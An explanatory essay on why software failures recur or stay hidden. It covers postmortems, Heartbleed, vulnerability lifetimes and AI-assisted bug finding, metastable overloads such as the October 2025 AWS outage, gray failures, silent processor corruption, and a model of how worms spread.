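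There is better evidence that discussing past performance can help people. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli's 2013 meta-analysis, *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples totalling 2,136 participants. People who held debriefs, structured discussions of how a task had gone, performed about 25% better on average than those in control groups. This supports the basic idea behind postmortems, but a team that debriefs after an exercise can soon try a similar task again. A software team may wait years for a similar outage, and its members may have changed by then.

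Another approach is to look for repeated failures. *FAIL* (2024) describes a program that uses language models to find and analyse news stories about software failures. The program identified 2,457 separate failures in 137,427 articles from 2010 to 2022. The paper reports that similar failures often recurred, both within the same organisation and at different ones, and that the consequences of failures had become more severe over the decade.

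This suggests that organisations often fail to learn enough from their own incidents or from other people's. The study did not compare organisations that write postmortems with those that do not, so it does not show that postmortems are useless. News coverage also favours large companies, which run more software and so have more chances to repeat a failure. The growing severity may simply mean that people now depend more on software.

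How often failures recur also depends on what counts as the same failure. Cloudflare's outages of 18 November and 5 December 2025 both began with a change that reached the whole network without a staged rollout, but they involved different code. The second outage was a repeat if failures are classified by how the change was released, and not if they are classified by the faulty code.

The two outages also show that a diagnosis does not protect anyone until the repair is in place. Cloudflare published a detailed account of the first outage within a day, but staging every configuration change required a new system, which took until the following spring. Adding a missing test, by contrast, might take an afternoon. A company that measures the share of action items it completes can therefore score well by doing the easy ones and postponing the redesign that matters most. If it completes 150 of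 200 items, it has finished 75%, but the remaining 50 may include most of the benefit.

Google's reviewers check whether repairs have the right priority, and the company surveys its teams about whether the process supports their work, but its chapter gives no completion rates for the repairs. Nash suggests tracking how many people read reports or attend review meetings. In 2022, 85 to 100 people attended each monthly meeting of one such programme at IBM. Attendance is a sign of interest, but people can learn a lot about an outage and still lack the time or money to prevent the next one.

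A company could test its postmortems more directly by checking, for each new incident, whether an earlier postmortem had identified the same weakness and whether anyone had made the repair. If the repair was never made, the company has a problem with follow-through, but if the failure happened despite the repair, the diagnosis was probably incomplete. The numbers would be small, and reviewers would have to agree in advance on what counts as the same weakness, but the results would be easier to interpret than a change in MTTR.

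### Delivery stability as AI coding tools spread

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, runs the largest regular surveys of how well software teams release changes. The surveys give some idea of whether teams are keeping failures under control as AI tools help them write more code, but they do not directly test whether postmortems help.

According to TechTarget, DORA estimated from its 2024 survey that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput (the speed and volume of releases) and a 7.2% fall in stability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed nearly 5,000 people that summer, found that teams that used more AI had higher throughput but still had less stable releases.

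DORA measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate correction and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. RedMonk (2025) explains that DORA has counted recovery time as part of throughput since 2024 because the measures fitted together better that way. A team that breaks its service more often but repairs it faster can therefore appear both quicker and less stable.

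Google Cloud (2025) suggests that AI leads some teams to make changes faster than they can test them, and that teams with good automated tests and quick feedback cope better. This is plausible, but the survey relies on people's descriptions of their own work and cannot establish the cause. Teams that adopt AI quickly may also take more risks in other ways.

A small increase in the failure rate can matter a lot when a team also releases more often. A team with 1,000 releases a year and a 5% failure rate has 50 failed releases. With 1,200 releases and a 6% rate, it has 72. In DORA's 2026 calculator for estimating the returns on AI tools, an example company's failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, and the extra downtime costs it $344,000 (InfoQ, 2026). DORA assumed that rise for the example and did not take it from a new survey.

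More recent data suggest that teams are adapting, at least before release. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) covers more than 22 million automated runs that built and tested software in August 2026. The share that succeeded on the main version of teams' code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken versions sooner. The data come from CircleCI, which sells the service that performs these runs, and they do not cover failures that users experience. A change can pass every automated test and still fail in use, as CrowdStrike's did.

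## Why did defects such as Heartbleed stay hidden for years?

A company can write a postmortem only after someone has noticed a failure. Heartbleed, a defect in software that protects web traffic, let anyone on the internet copy passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The feedback loop stopped at its second step, detection, and servers ran the defective code for two years before anyone reported it.

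### A message with a false length

Heartbleed was a defect in OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code that many websites used for secure connections. The March 2012 release of OpenSSL added a feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back.

OpenSSL did not check the stated length. Suppose an attacker sends the word "bird" and says it is 60,000 characters long. The server copies the four letters and the next 59,996 characters of its memory, then sends them all back. That memory might contain another visitor's password, or the private key the server uses to prove its identity. The patch made OpenSSL discard any request whose stated length exceeded its real length.

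Ordinary programs stated the right length, so ordinary use never triggered the defect, however many servers ran it. When an attacker triggered it, the server usually kept running, so there was no crash to report. Mutton (2014) noted in *Certificate revocation* that most server logs were also unlikely to show the theft. Bishop and Bloomfield's theory of how use and repair improve a program assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, but an attacker looks for inputs that ordinary users never send.

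Few people were checking the code either. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues write in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that OpenSSL received "negligible support" although most websites depended on it for security. They think a code review would probably have found the defect. OpenSSL turned Heartbeat on by default, although it was meant for another kind of connection and websites did not need it. Neel Mehta of Google found the defect on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently 12 days later, so it may not have been very hard for experts to find once they looked.

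### Why a patch was not enough

OpenSSL announced the defect and released the patch on 7 April. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that 24% to 55% of the secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable then. The range is wide because they began scanning two days later, when many sites had already patched. They got the upper figure by multiplying the share of secure sites that supported Heartbeat (60%) by the share of those that ran server software known to be affected (91%).

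Popular sites patched quickly. Five of the top 100 were still vulnerable after 22 hours, and none after 48. Among secure sites in the top million, the vulnerable share fell from 11.5% on 9 April to 3.1% on 4 June, but changed little after about the first two weeks. Many of the vulnerable machines elsewhere on the internet were devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras that their owners often could not patch.

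Email reminders sped up patching of the remaining servers. The researchers randomly split their contacts for these servers into two groups and emailed one group first. After eight days, 39.5% of that group had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the other.

The patch stopped further leaks, but it did not protect keys that attackers had already copied. Browsers use a site's certificate to check which key belongs to the site, and the certificate remains valid until it expires or its issuer revokes it. Netcraft, an internet security company, explained that an attacker with the old key could therefore impersonate the site even after it had patched OpenSSL and obtained a new certificate. On connections without an extra protection called forward secrecy, the attacker could also decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

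To clean up fully, a site had to install the patch, create a new key, get a certificate for it and have the old certificate revoked. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% patched within about a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% reused the old key, so the new certificate added no protection, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. The most careful sites had probably finished before the first scan, so these figures describe the slower ones. But Dumitraș (2014), who worked on a separate study, reports that more than 87% of vulnerable certificates had not been revoked after three weeks.

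Revocation was also expensive. Cloudflare estimated that distributing the list of its customers' revoked certificates would cost about $400,000 a month in network traffic.

It is unclear whether anyone exploited Heartbleed before it was announced on 7 April. Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from four networks, and the first attempt they found came 21 hours after the announcement. The recordings covered only certain months. They are good evidence against widespread scanning in those months, but an attacker with a few chosen targets could easily have escaped notice.

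### How long do vulnerabilities survive?

By OpenSSL's standards, Heartbleed did not last long. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, studied 5,914 vulnerabilities (defects that an attacker could exploit) in 11 open-source projects. They measured the time from the change that introduced each one to the change that fixed it, and estimated the first date from the code's history where nobody had recorded it. These are some of the averages:

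| Project | Average time in the code |
|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 2.1 years |
| FFmpeg (video software) | 3.0 years |
| Firefox (web browser) | 3.7 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 years |
| PHP (programming language for websites) | 7.9 years |
| Tcpdump (network monitor) | 8.7 years |

Across all the vulnerabilities the average was 4.1 years, and the times roughly followed an exponential distribution. The share that survives longer than t years is then

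e^(−t/4.1).

If vulnerability lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with an average of 4.1 years, half of vulnerabilities are fixed within about 2.8 years (4.1 × ln 2), but about 9% last more than ten. Heartbleed lasted 2.3 years from the day a programmer added it to the code. Under the same distribution, with OpenSSL's average of 7.1 years, only about 28% of vulnerabilities would be fixed that soon.

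Under this distribution, a vulnerability that has survived for ten years is no more likely to be found in the next year than a new one. The true averages may be longer, because the study includes only vulnerabilities that someone found.

Ordinary bugs seem to be found sooner. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) examined 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel and found a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7. The methods differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that ordinary bugs annoy users, while a vulnerability may bother nobody until an attack. Even so, one memory leak, which a programmer introduced in 2006 while fixing something else, lasted 19 years. Reproducing it meant running a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes.

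Qu also reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. Much of this rise probably comes from better records. Qu's analysis relies on a label that links each fix to the change that caused the bug, and Beale (2026) reports in *Security Fix Dynamics* that the share of kernel changes with that label tripled between 2015 and 2018.

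### Do many eyes make bugs shallow?

In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people can read and test a program, someone will quickly find each bug and someone will see how to fix it. Heartbleed is the usual counterexample, because the code was public and much of the web ran it.

Some evidence does support the saying. In Qu's data, bugs in drivers for CAN bus, a network used in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, while those in BPF, a part of the kernel that gets much more automated testing, lasted 1.1 years. Pebblebed, the firm where Qu works, reports that 117 especially effective reviewers caught kernel bugs nearly twice as fast as everyone else, though they may have worked on code where bugs are easier to spot. Shi, Zou and colleagues found in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*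 that both programs became less vulnerable over the years.

Comparisons between whole projects are less informative. Chromium has many paid engineers and its vulnerabilities have short lifetimes, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes closely follow the age of a project's code.

Programmers have reviewed the central parts of the Linux kernel more heavily than its drivers. If review had removed most of the defects there, better tools should find relatively few new ones. When such tools spread in 2026, fixes to older code rose to 4.5 times their previous level in the central parts, compared with 3.4 times in drivers. Researchers may have searched the central parts more, but many defects clearly remained there.

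The saying therefore seems roughly right for bugs that interfere with people's work. A million more users do little to expose a silent defect like Heartbleed unless some of them examine the code or test it with unusual inputs.

### Money, fuzzing and safer languages

Soon after Heartbleed, large technology companies began to pay for work on OpenSSL and other shared libraries through the Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative. Support is still uneven. In October 2026, after a security problem with PHP coincided with outages at many websites, Quintin (2026) wrote in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that a few volunteers maintained PHP, and urged companies to contribute money and staff.

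Programmers also used fuzzing more, which feeds a program millions of random or altered inputs and checks for crashes. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter them further. A fuzzer that checked only for crashes could easily have missed Heartbleed, so engineers often add a sanitizer, a tool that reports when a program reads memory it should not. In late 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which continuously tests open-source projects this way.

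By 2022, a fuzzer called syzkaller had led to more than 3,000 fixes in the Linux kernel. Yet Alexopoulos and colleagues found no visible fall in how long the kernel's memory-related vulnerabilities lasted. One reason may be that fuzzers keep reaching new parts of old code. For example, syzkaller found two of the study's longest-lived vulnerabilities, both in USB drivers, after about 13 years. Another reason may be that many bugs found soon after they appear are never recorded as vulnerabilities, so the average leaves out many of the bugs that fuzzing catches fastest.

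Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent many of these defects. A Rust program normally checks that it is reading within the message, so a false length would produce an error instead of a leak. The first recorded vulnerability in the Linux kernel's Rust code appeared on the same day as 159 in its C code, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average*. That comparison overstates Rust's advantage, because the kernel contains far more C. Rewriting old C code is slow and can introduce new bugs.

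### Old defects that AI models found

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another for 16 years in FFmpeg. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave access only to about 50 organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026).

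Critics questioned how new some of these findings were. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that MIT fixed one of the showcased defects in its own copy of the code in 2007, a year before the FreeBSD operating system adopted an unfixed copy. It argues that the model merely recalled the fix from its training data. Even if it did, the fix had been public for almost two decades and nobody had applied it to FreeBSD.

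Raw counts can also exaggerate what a search has found. A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings in six open-source projects to 99 checked reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

According to the Linux kernel's records, developers fixed 8,283 vulnerabilities in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with about 3,000 a year in 2024 and 2025. The share more than ten years old rose from about 16% to 25%. By the third quarter, they were fixing code more than six months old at about three times the historical rate, after Beale adjusted for better labelling.

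Since the old code had not changed, the increase mainly reflects better detection. AI is the likely cause, though the evidence is circumstantial. Contributors declared some use of AI in 30% of the fixes to older code, and first-time contributors made twelve times as many fixes to that code as in late 2025. Claude models did the data analysis for Beale's paper and wrote nearly all of its text.

A simple model gives some idea of how long the backlog might last. Suppose that each defect has its own rate of discovery, λ, and that these rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the number of defects with rates near λ is proportional to 1/λ. For code that is t years old, the rate of new discoveries is then

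∫ λe^(−λt) × (k/λ) dλ = k/t,

where k is a constant. This matches the kernel's record before 2026, when the rate of fixes fell roughly in proportion to the age of the code. Now suppose that better tools multiply every λ by A when the code is a years old. After s more years, the rate of discoveries is

Ak/(a + As).

For ten-year-old code and A = 3, discoveries jump to three times their old rate and then take 10/3 ≈ 3.3 years to fall by half. The real backlog could last longer if the tools keep improving. The model also doesn't account for the larger increase in older code in 2026.

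### Can maintainers keep up?

Kernel developers have nearly kept up so far. Between April and September 2026 they made three times as many fixes to older code as in the same months of 2025. The number of reviewers rose by half, and each reviewed about 70% more. The share of fixes with a recorded review slipped from 54% to 49%, but the share with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7%. The drop in testing matters because fixes can be faulty too. Before 2026, there was about one follow-up fix within two years for every 13 fixes.

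Delays can grow much faster than the workload. In a simple queue, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time that the maintainers are busy. If they are busy 30% of the time and the work increases two and a half times, ρ rises to 75% and the wait becomes seven times as long:

(0.75/0.25) / (0.30/0.70) = 7.

Beale uses these numbers only as an illustration, since nobody has measured how busy kernel developers are.

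Smaller projects have fewer people to share the work. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In early 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reported vulnerabilities after a flood of AI-written reports describing nonexistent functions and crashes. Later reports were much better but still numerous. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says each report takes hours to days to assess, and good ones take longer than bad ones. The reports rarely include a fix, but he can usually write one quickly once he has confirmed the problem. Diagnosis has therefore replaced detection as the slow step in the feedback loop.

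The largest projects are struggling too. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which they were the worst affected by low-quality AI contributions and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

Maintainers also have to copy each fix into the older versions they still support. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied 6,464 kernel vulnerabilities and found that newer versions got fixes sooner, while some vulnerabilities in older versions stayed unfixed. A vulnerability's severity had almost no bearing on how quickly the fix arrived.

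## Why do some failures appear only in large systems?

Some of the worst failures of large services come from the way thousands of working parts affect one another. Unlike Heartbleed, they can't be found by reading a few lines of code. Others come from a handful of faulty machines among many thousands. Both kinds break the feedback loop at its first two steps, because small tests rarely create the conditions that cause them and monitoring may show nothing wrong when they happen.

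### How an overload sustains itself

A metastable failure is an overload that continues after the event that started it has ended. Nathan Bronson and three colleagues set out the idea in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), with examples based on failures at Facebook. They call a system stable if its load is low enough that it recovers from any temporary overload by itself. A vulnerable system also works normally, but a large enough disturbance, called the trigger, can push it into a failed state, in which it is busy all the time but completes very little useful work. A feedback loop called the sustaining effect then keeps the system overloaded.

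Retries can produce this effect. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800 new ones. A program that gets no answer within three seconds sends its request again, up to three times. A network fault then cuts the service's capacity for half a minute. Requests queue up, and once the wait exceeds three seconds, every attempt times out. Each new request now leads to four attempts, so demand is

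800 × (1 + 3) = 3,200 requests a second.

Engineers repair the network and capacity returns to 1,000, but demand stays at 3,200. The service works through its queue in order, so it spends its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. If n new requests arrive each second, the queue can shrink only when

4n < 1,000, or n < 250.

The service handled 800 new requests a second before the fault, but now the rate has to drop below 250 for it to recover. Once the queue has cleared, answers arrive on time, the retries stop, and the service can handle 800 again.

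*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version of this threshold. It is the system's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the sustaining effect can multiply the system's work. For caches, this factor can be very large. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives ten times as many requests as before. Its answers then arrive too late for the service to store them, so the cache stays empty.

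A company could avoid the danger by staying below the threshold, but in the retry example it would need enough servers for 3,200 requests a second to handle 800 safely. Charapko (2024), who worked on both papers, considers it acceptable to run a vulnerable system if its engineers understand it and protect its weak parts. That seems reasonable, since few companies would pay for four times the servers they normally use.

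### How common are metastable failures?

Huang and colleagues looked for this pattern in more than 600 public incident reports (Huang 2022, slides). They found 21 cases, including four each at Google, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS). (The paper's abstract gives 22.) The cases most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest lasted about three days. Retries sustained more than half of the cases.

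Self-sustaining overloads account for only about 3.5% of the incident reports, but they include at least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade. Both shares are uncertain because the researchers often had to judge from incomplete reports whether an overload had sustained itself, and because companies seldom publish reports on minor incidents.

Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon, welcomed Bronson's paper but thought it overstated how new the idea was, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew about such problems. Software engineers had also seen them before and used names such as "retry storm" and "death spiral". The common framework mainly helps engineers diagnose these failures, because those who see only the trigger may fix the wrong thing.

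Two of the cases led to repairs that made the next failure worse. After a 2013 outage, the music service Spotify added detailed logging of failed requests so that its engineers could understand the retries. In a later overload, writing those logs made each retry use more computing resources. In 2014, storage servers in an AWS database stopped retrying after several failed attempts to reach an overloaded service. AWS's engineers thought this had hindered recovery and decided that the servers should keep retrying. About a year later, storage servers in another AWS database, DynamoDB, kept retrying, and their requests sustained a new outage.

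### Load shedding, retry limits and backoff

If 1% of attempts fail at random, three retries reduce the failures that users see to one in 100 million and add only about 1% to the load. But when attempts fail because the service is overloaded, each retry adds load and makes the next failure more likely. Retries also multiply across layers of services. If a request passes through three services, each of which makes up to four attempts to reach the next, one request can become 4³ = 64 requests.

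A lower retry limit reduces the multiplication. With one retry per request instead of three, the example service would recover once new requests fell below 500 a second, but it still wouldn't recover at 800. A better rule would limit retries to 10% of all new requests. Total demand would then never exceed 880 requests a second, and the service would recover as soon as its capacity returned. However, fewer failed requests would be retried during a small fault.

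With backoff, a program waits longer before each retry, for example one second, then two, then four. Engineers usually add a random delay so that thousands of programs do not all retry at the same moment. A short overload then has time to end. During a long overload, however, a program that makes three retries still makes all three, only later.

Load shedding means refusing some requests so that the service can answer the rest on time. Suppose the example service keeps its queue short and immediately refuses whatever it cannot handle. It accepts 1,000 of the 3,200 attempts, so about 31% succeed and fewer requests need a retry. If refusing requests took no work, demand would fall to about 2,000, then 1,500, then 1,200, and the overload would end without any drop in new requests. In practice, refusing requests takes some work. Many services also have no load shedding ready, so engineers have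 to block traffic by hand without knowing how much to block, or restart servers to empty the queues. Over 55% of the cases Huang and colleagues found involved reducing the load directly.

### Why tests miss the tipping point

A metastable failure can also occur in a small system. Huang and colleagues caused one in a database on three servers handling about 6,200 requests a second. The database recovered when they cut the main server's processing power by 78% for ten seconds, but when they cut it by 80% for the same time, successful requests fell by about 90% and had not recovered several minutes later. An 80% cut did no lasting harm if it lasted nine seconds, or if the load was about 30% lower.

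A test therefore has to combine the right load, trigger and duration. Large services meet more of these combinations because they run all the time and have more parts that can slow down. In one Azure case, on the Friday before a long weekend, engineers released code that used too much processing power. The release seemed fine while traffic was light, but the service became overloaded when people returned to work. A canary release that weekend could have missed the problem for the same reason.

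Twitter caused a metastable failure in a test by raising the load on a live service during a busy day. As more requests waited, the service held more data in memory and spent longer on garbage collection, which frees memory that is no longer needed. That left less time for answering requests, so the queue grew. Operators reduced the load three times, to below its pre-test level, but the service recovered only when they restarted it. The problem never became an outage, partly because engineers were watching.

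AWS has tried to find such tipping points without stress-testing every setting on the real service. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) start with a mathematical model that runs in seconds and can cover thousands of settings. They check the most worrying settings in a simulation, then on real servers running simulated work, and finally in a stress test of the real service.

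In one simulation, a server can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returns to five. If the queue can hold 150 requests, the server is still overloaded half an hour later, but if it can hold only 35, the server recovers. This is probably because a request that joins a full queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, by which time its client has stopped waiting, while one that joins a full queue of 35 waits only 3.5 seconds. A long queue lets the server avoid refusing requests during a brief surge, but here it also prolongs the overload.

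The models leave out a lot. On real servers, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet explained the difference. They say operators put little trust in a prediction until a test on the real service confirms it. AWS is already using the method on some of its services, and the stated goal is to rule out metastable failures in all of them.

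### Can a system be proved safe from them?

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that earlier work describes the symptoms of metastable failures, mainly overload, but not their cause. They trace these failures to components that each behave sensibly alone but disrupt one another in a loop. In a retry storm, the client repeats a request to make sure it gets an answer, while the server works through everything in its queue. Together, these two behaviors keep the overload going.

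This account also covers failures that don't involve an overload. At a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, the number of active servers kept rising and falling. The researchers designed a new program to manage the servers and proved that it would settle again after any disturbance of a specified kind. Their general rule is to put off actions that might disrupt other parts of the system until it has settled, and then to take them only tentatively.

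For retry storms, they recommend handling new requests before retries, perhaps by keeping the two in separate queues. In their model, this can remove the failure without the delay that backoff adds. Backoff also removed the failure, but limiting retries alone did not. In the earlier example, this priority would let the service answer all 800 new requests on time and leave capacity for 200 requests a second from the backlog.

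One proof can cover many faults, including ones nobody has found. But it covers only the disturbances the designers specified and, like proofs of aircraft software, it applies to a model of the system. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call their method a modest first step. Such a proof is also much easier to write for one new program than for a cloud service that hundreds of teams have built over many years.

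### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, an outage began at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia and lasted more than 14 hours. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the disrupted services. Engineers corrected the original fault in less than three hours, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains why the outage lasted so much longer.

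The failure began in the system that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that computers use to turn a name into a network address. One program regularly creates a new plan of addresses, and three copies of a second program apply it. AWS runs three copies so that updates can continue if one fails.

The failure that night could not have happened with a single copy. One copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, a faster copy had installed a much newer plan there. The slow copy overwrote this with its old plan. The fast copy then routinely deleted outdated plans, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB's main entry with no addresses, and none of the three copies could repair it.

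Engineers restored the entry by hand at 2:25 a.m. By then the outage had spread to EC2, which rents virtual machines to customers. For each physical server, an EC2 program keeps a lease, a temporary record that it is managing that server. The program renews leases every few minutes using DynamoDB, so many expired during the outage. Customers' existing machines kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on servers whose leases had expired.

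When DynamoDB returned, the program began to renew the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after DynamoDB was working again. The engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart the program's machines, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

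The recovery then caused more problems. New machines started, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Another part of AWS checks whether machines are healthy and removes from service those that fail. Because the new machines lacked their settings, healthy equipment alternately failed and passed the checks. The extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered an automatic response that removed even more capacity. Engineers switched off that response at 9:36 a.m., and connection errors fell.

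The lease program could pass a small test and still fail in a large system. Suppose, as a made-up example, that it can process 100 renewal attempts a second and that each attempt expires after a minute. It can renew the leases of 5,000 servers in 50 seconds, but with 50,000 servers it processes only the first 6,000 attempts before the rest expire. It then spends more than seven minutes on the expired attempts, while new ones join the queue and the first 6,000 leases come due again.

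AWS already tested EC2 at large scale, but it is now adding tests of this recovery process. It also plans to limit incoming work based on queue length, and to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove. It switched off the DNS programs worldwide until it could fix the defect that started the outage. That fix prevents the same trigger from recurring, but the other changes may matter more, because something else could make thousands of leases expire at once.

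### When the monitor reports that all is well

In the AWS outage, the monitoring system treated healthy machines as faulty. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines a gray failure as the opposite case, in which users notice a problem but the system's own checks find none. The researchers worked mainly at Microsoft and say that gray failures were behind most of its cloud incidents, though they give no count.

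A common check is the heartbeat, a short message that a machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. If the part of a program that answers requests gets stuck but the part that sends heartbeats still works, the monitor will register the machine as healthy and will not replace it. In one Azure case, virtual machines lost their network connections, possibly because of a faulty driver. Their heartbeats took another route, through the physical computer that hosted them, so the failure triggered no response until a customer complained.

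Automatic recovery can spread a gray failure. One of Azure's storage servers was running out of space, but a bug hid this from the program that decides where to store data. The program kept sending data to the server, which crashed, restarted and crashed again. Azure eventually took the server out of service, which left less total storage space. More servers filled up and crashed in the same way, until much of the system failed.

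Spare equipment can also make gray failures more common. Data centres have several central switches, so that if one stops, traffic can go through the others. But a switch that silently loses some messages has not stopped, and traffic keeps going through it. If a request needs answers from m servers, and each message takes one of n switches at random, the chance that the request uses a particular switch is

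1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m.

Suppose each switch is bad 0.1% of the time. With ten switches, at least one is bad about 1% of the time, but with 100 it is almost 10%. Suppose also that each request contacts every server, and that each server's traffic passes through a randomly chosen switch. In a test with ten servers and 100 switches, only about a tenth of requests would use a given bad switch, and engineers could easily dismiss the occasional delay. With 500 servers, 99.3% of requests would use it, so one bad switch can delay nearly every request.

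The best remedy is to measure what users experience. Microsoft times test messages between servers across its network and combines the results from many machines to work out which switch is at fault. Too many test messages can further strain a system that is already in trouble. The method also needs a clear measure of failure, which is harder to find when some of an AI model's servers give slightly worse answers than the rest.

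### Processors that give wrong answers

In 2021, researchers at Meta (then Facebook) and Google reported that some processors have small manufacturing or ageing defects that produce wrong results without any error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. It violates programmers' normal assumption that a processor either calculates correctly or stops.

Meta discovered one case because files were missing from a database. A program calculated each file's size before decompressing it. For some files it got zero, so it treated them as empty and did not save them. The logs showed no errors. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers traced the problem to one machine and then to core 59, one of the units in its processor that carry out instructions. The core calculated 1.1⁵² correctly, but when it calculated 1.1⁵³ and rounded down,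 it always returned 0 instead of 156.

Meta tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors. Google estimated a similar rate of a few defective cores per several thousand machines, according to Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* In *Veritas*, Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) put the rate that large companies report at about one processor in 1,000, but add that nobody has published how often these processors corrupt a program's results.

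At a rate of one defective processor in a thousand, a company with ten processors has about a 1% chance of owning a defective one, while a company with 100,000 can expect about 100. Even a laboratory with a defective processor may never run the calculation that exposes it. *Cores that don't count*, a paper by Google researchers, warns that a small change to a program can greatly alter how reliably it runs on a defective core. Engineers might then blame the change, reverse it and see the errors stop, even though the code was correct.

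Companies can look for bad cores by regularly running calculations with known answers on every machine. They can also run important calculations on two machines and compare the results, but this takes twice as much computing. Ordinary safeguards for stored data, such as checksums, offer less protection. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file to reveal later changes, so it won't reveal an error that happened before it was calculated.

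Encryption can turn a small error into a large loss. One of Google's faulty cores encrypted data in a way that only the same core could decrypt. Rubrik (2026), a data-security company, had a similar problem when some of its encrypted data failed a built-in check and could not be read. Its engineers reviewed the code and ran stress tests but found no bug. The cause was a single processor instruction that sometimes returned the wrong result on one rented virtual machine. Once the engineers knew this, they recovered all the data.

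## What happens when an attack spreads faster than the patch?

A gym that installs the renewal-date patch a month late loses little, because nobody is trying to make its program fail. But when a patch fixes a security defect, attackers can break into any computer whose owner hasn't installed it yet. Distribution, the last step of the feedback loop, then becomes a race between owners and attackers. Worms (programs that copy themselves from one vulnerable computer to the next) have infected computers even when the patch had been available for weeks or months.

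### Why owners install patches late

Ideally, whoever finds a defect tells the maker privately, and the maker announces the defect and releases a patch on the same day. The main danger then lies between the patch's release and its installation by the owner. If attackers find the defect first, they can strike before a patch exists, in what is called a zero-day attack.

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. The Heartbleed patch added a check on a message's length, which was a strong hint to try a false length. MalwareTips' *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* quotes a researcher at VulnCheck, a security company, who expects attackers to turn patches into working attacks quickly. An owner who waits to install a patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

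Owners still have reasons to wait. A patch can break other programs, so careful administrators test it first, and installing it may mean restarting a machine that a hospital or factory is using. The instructions can also be confusing. In July 2002, Microsoft released a patch for its SQL Server database that left out another fix the database needed to run normally (Microsoft, 2002). Administrators who installed the two in the wrong order could overwrite the security patch.

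Some owners don't know they have the vulnerable program. The same defect was in a database engine that came with other Microsoft products, including a version of Office for programmers.

### How fast a worm grows

Worms spread much like infectious diseases. Let i be the infected share of the vulnerable machines, and β the rate at which one infected machine would find new victims if all the others were still uninfected. As the infected share grows, more attempts hit machines that already have the worm, so

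di/dt = βi(1 − i).

The number of infected machines follows a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. If each infected machine tries r random internet addresses a second, and N of the 2³² possible addresses belong to vulnerable machines, the early growth rate is β = rN/2³² per second. At that rate, the number doubles every (ln 2)/β seconds.

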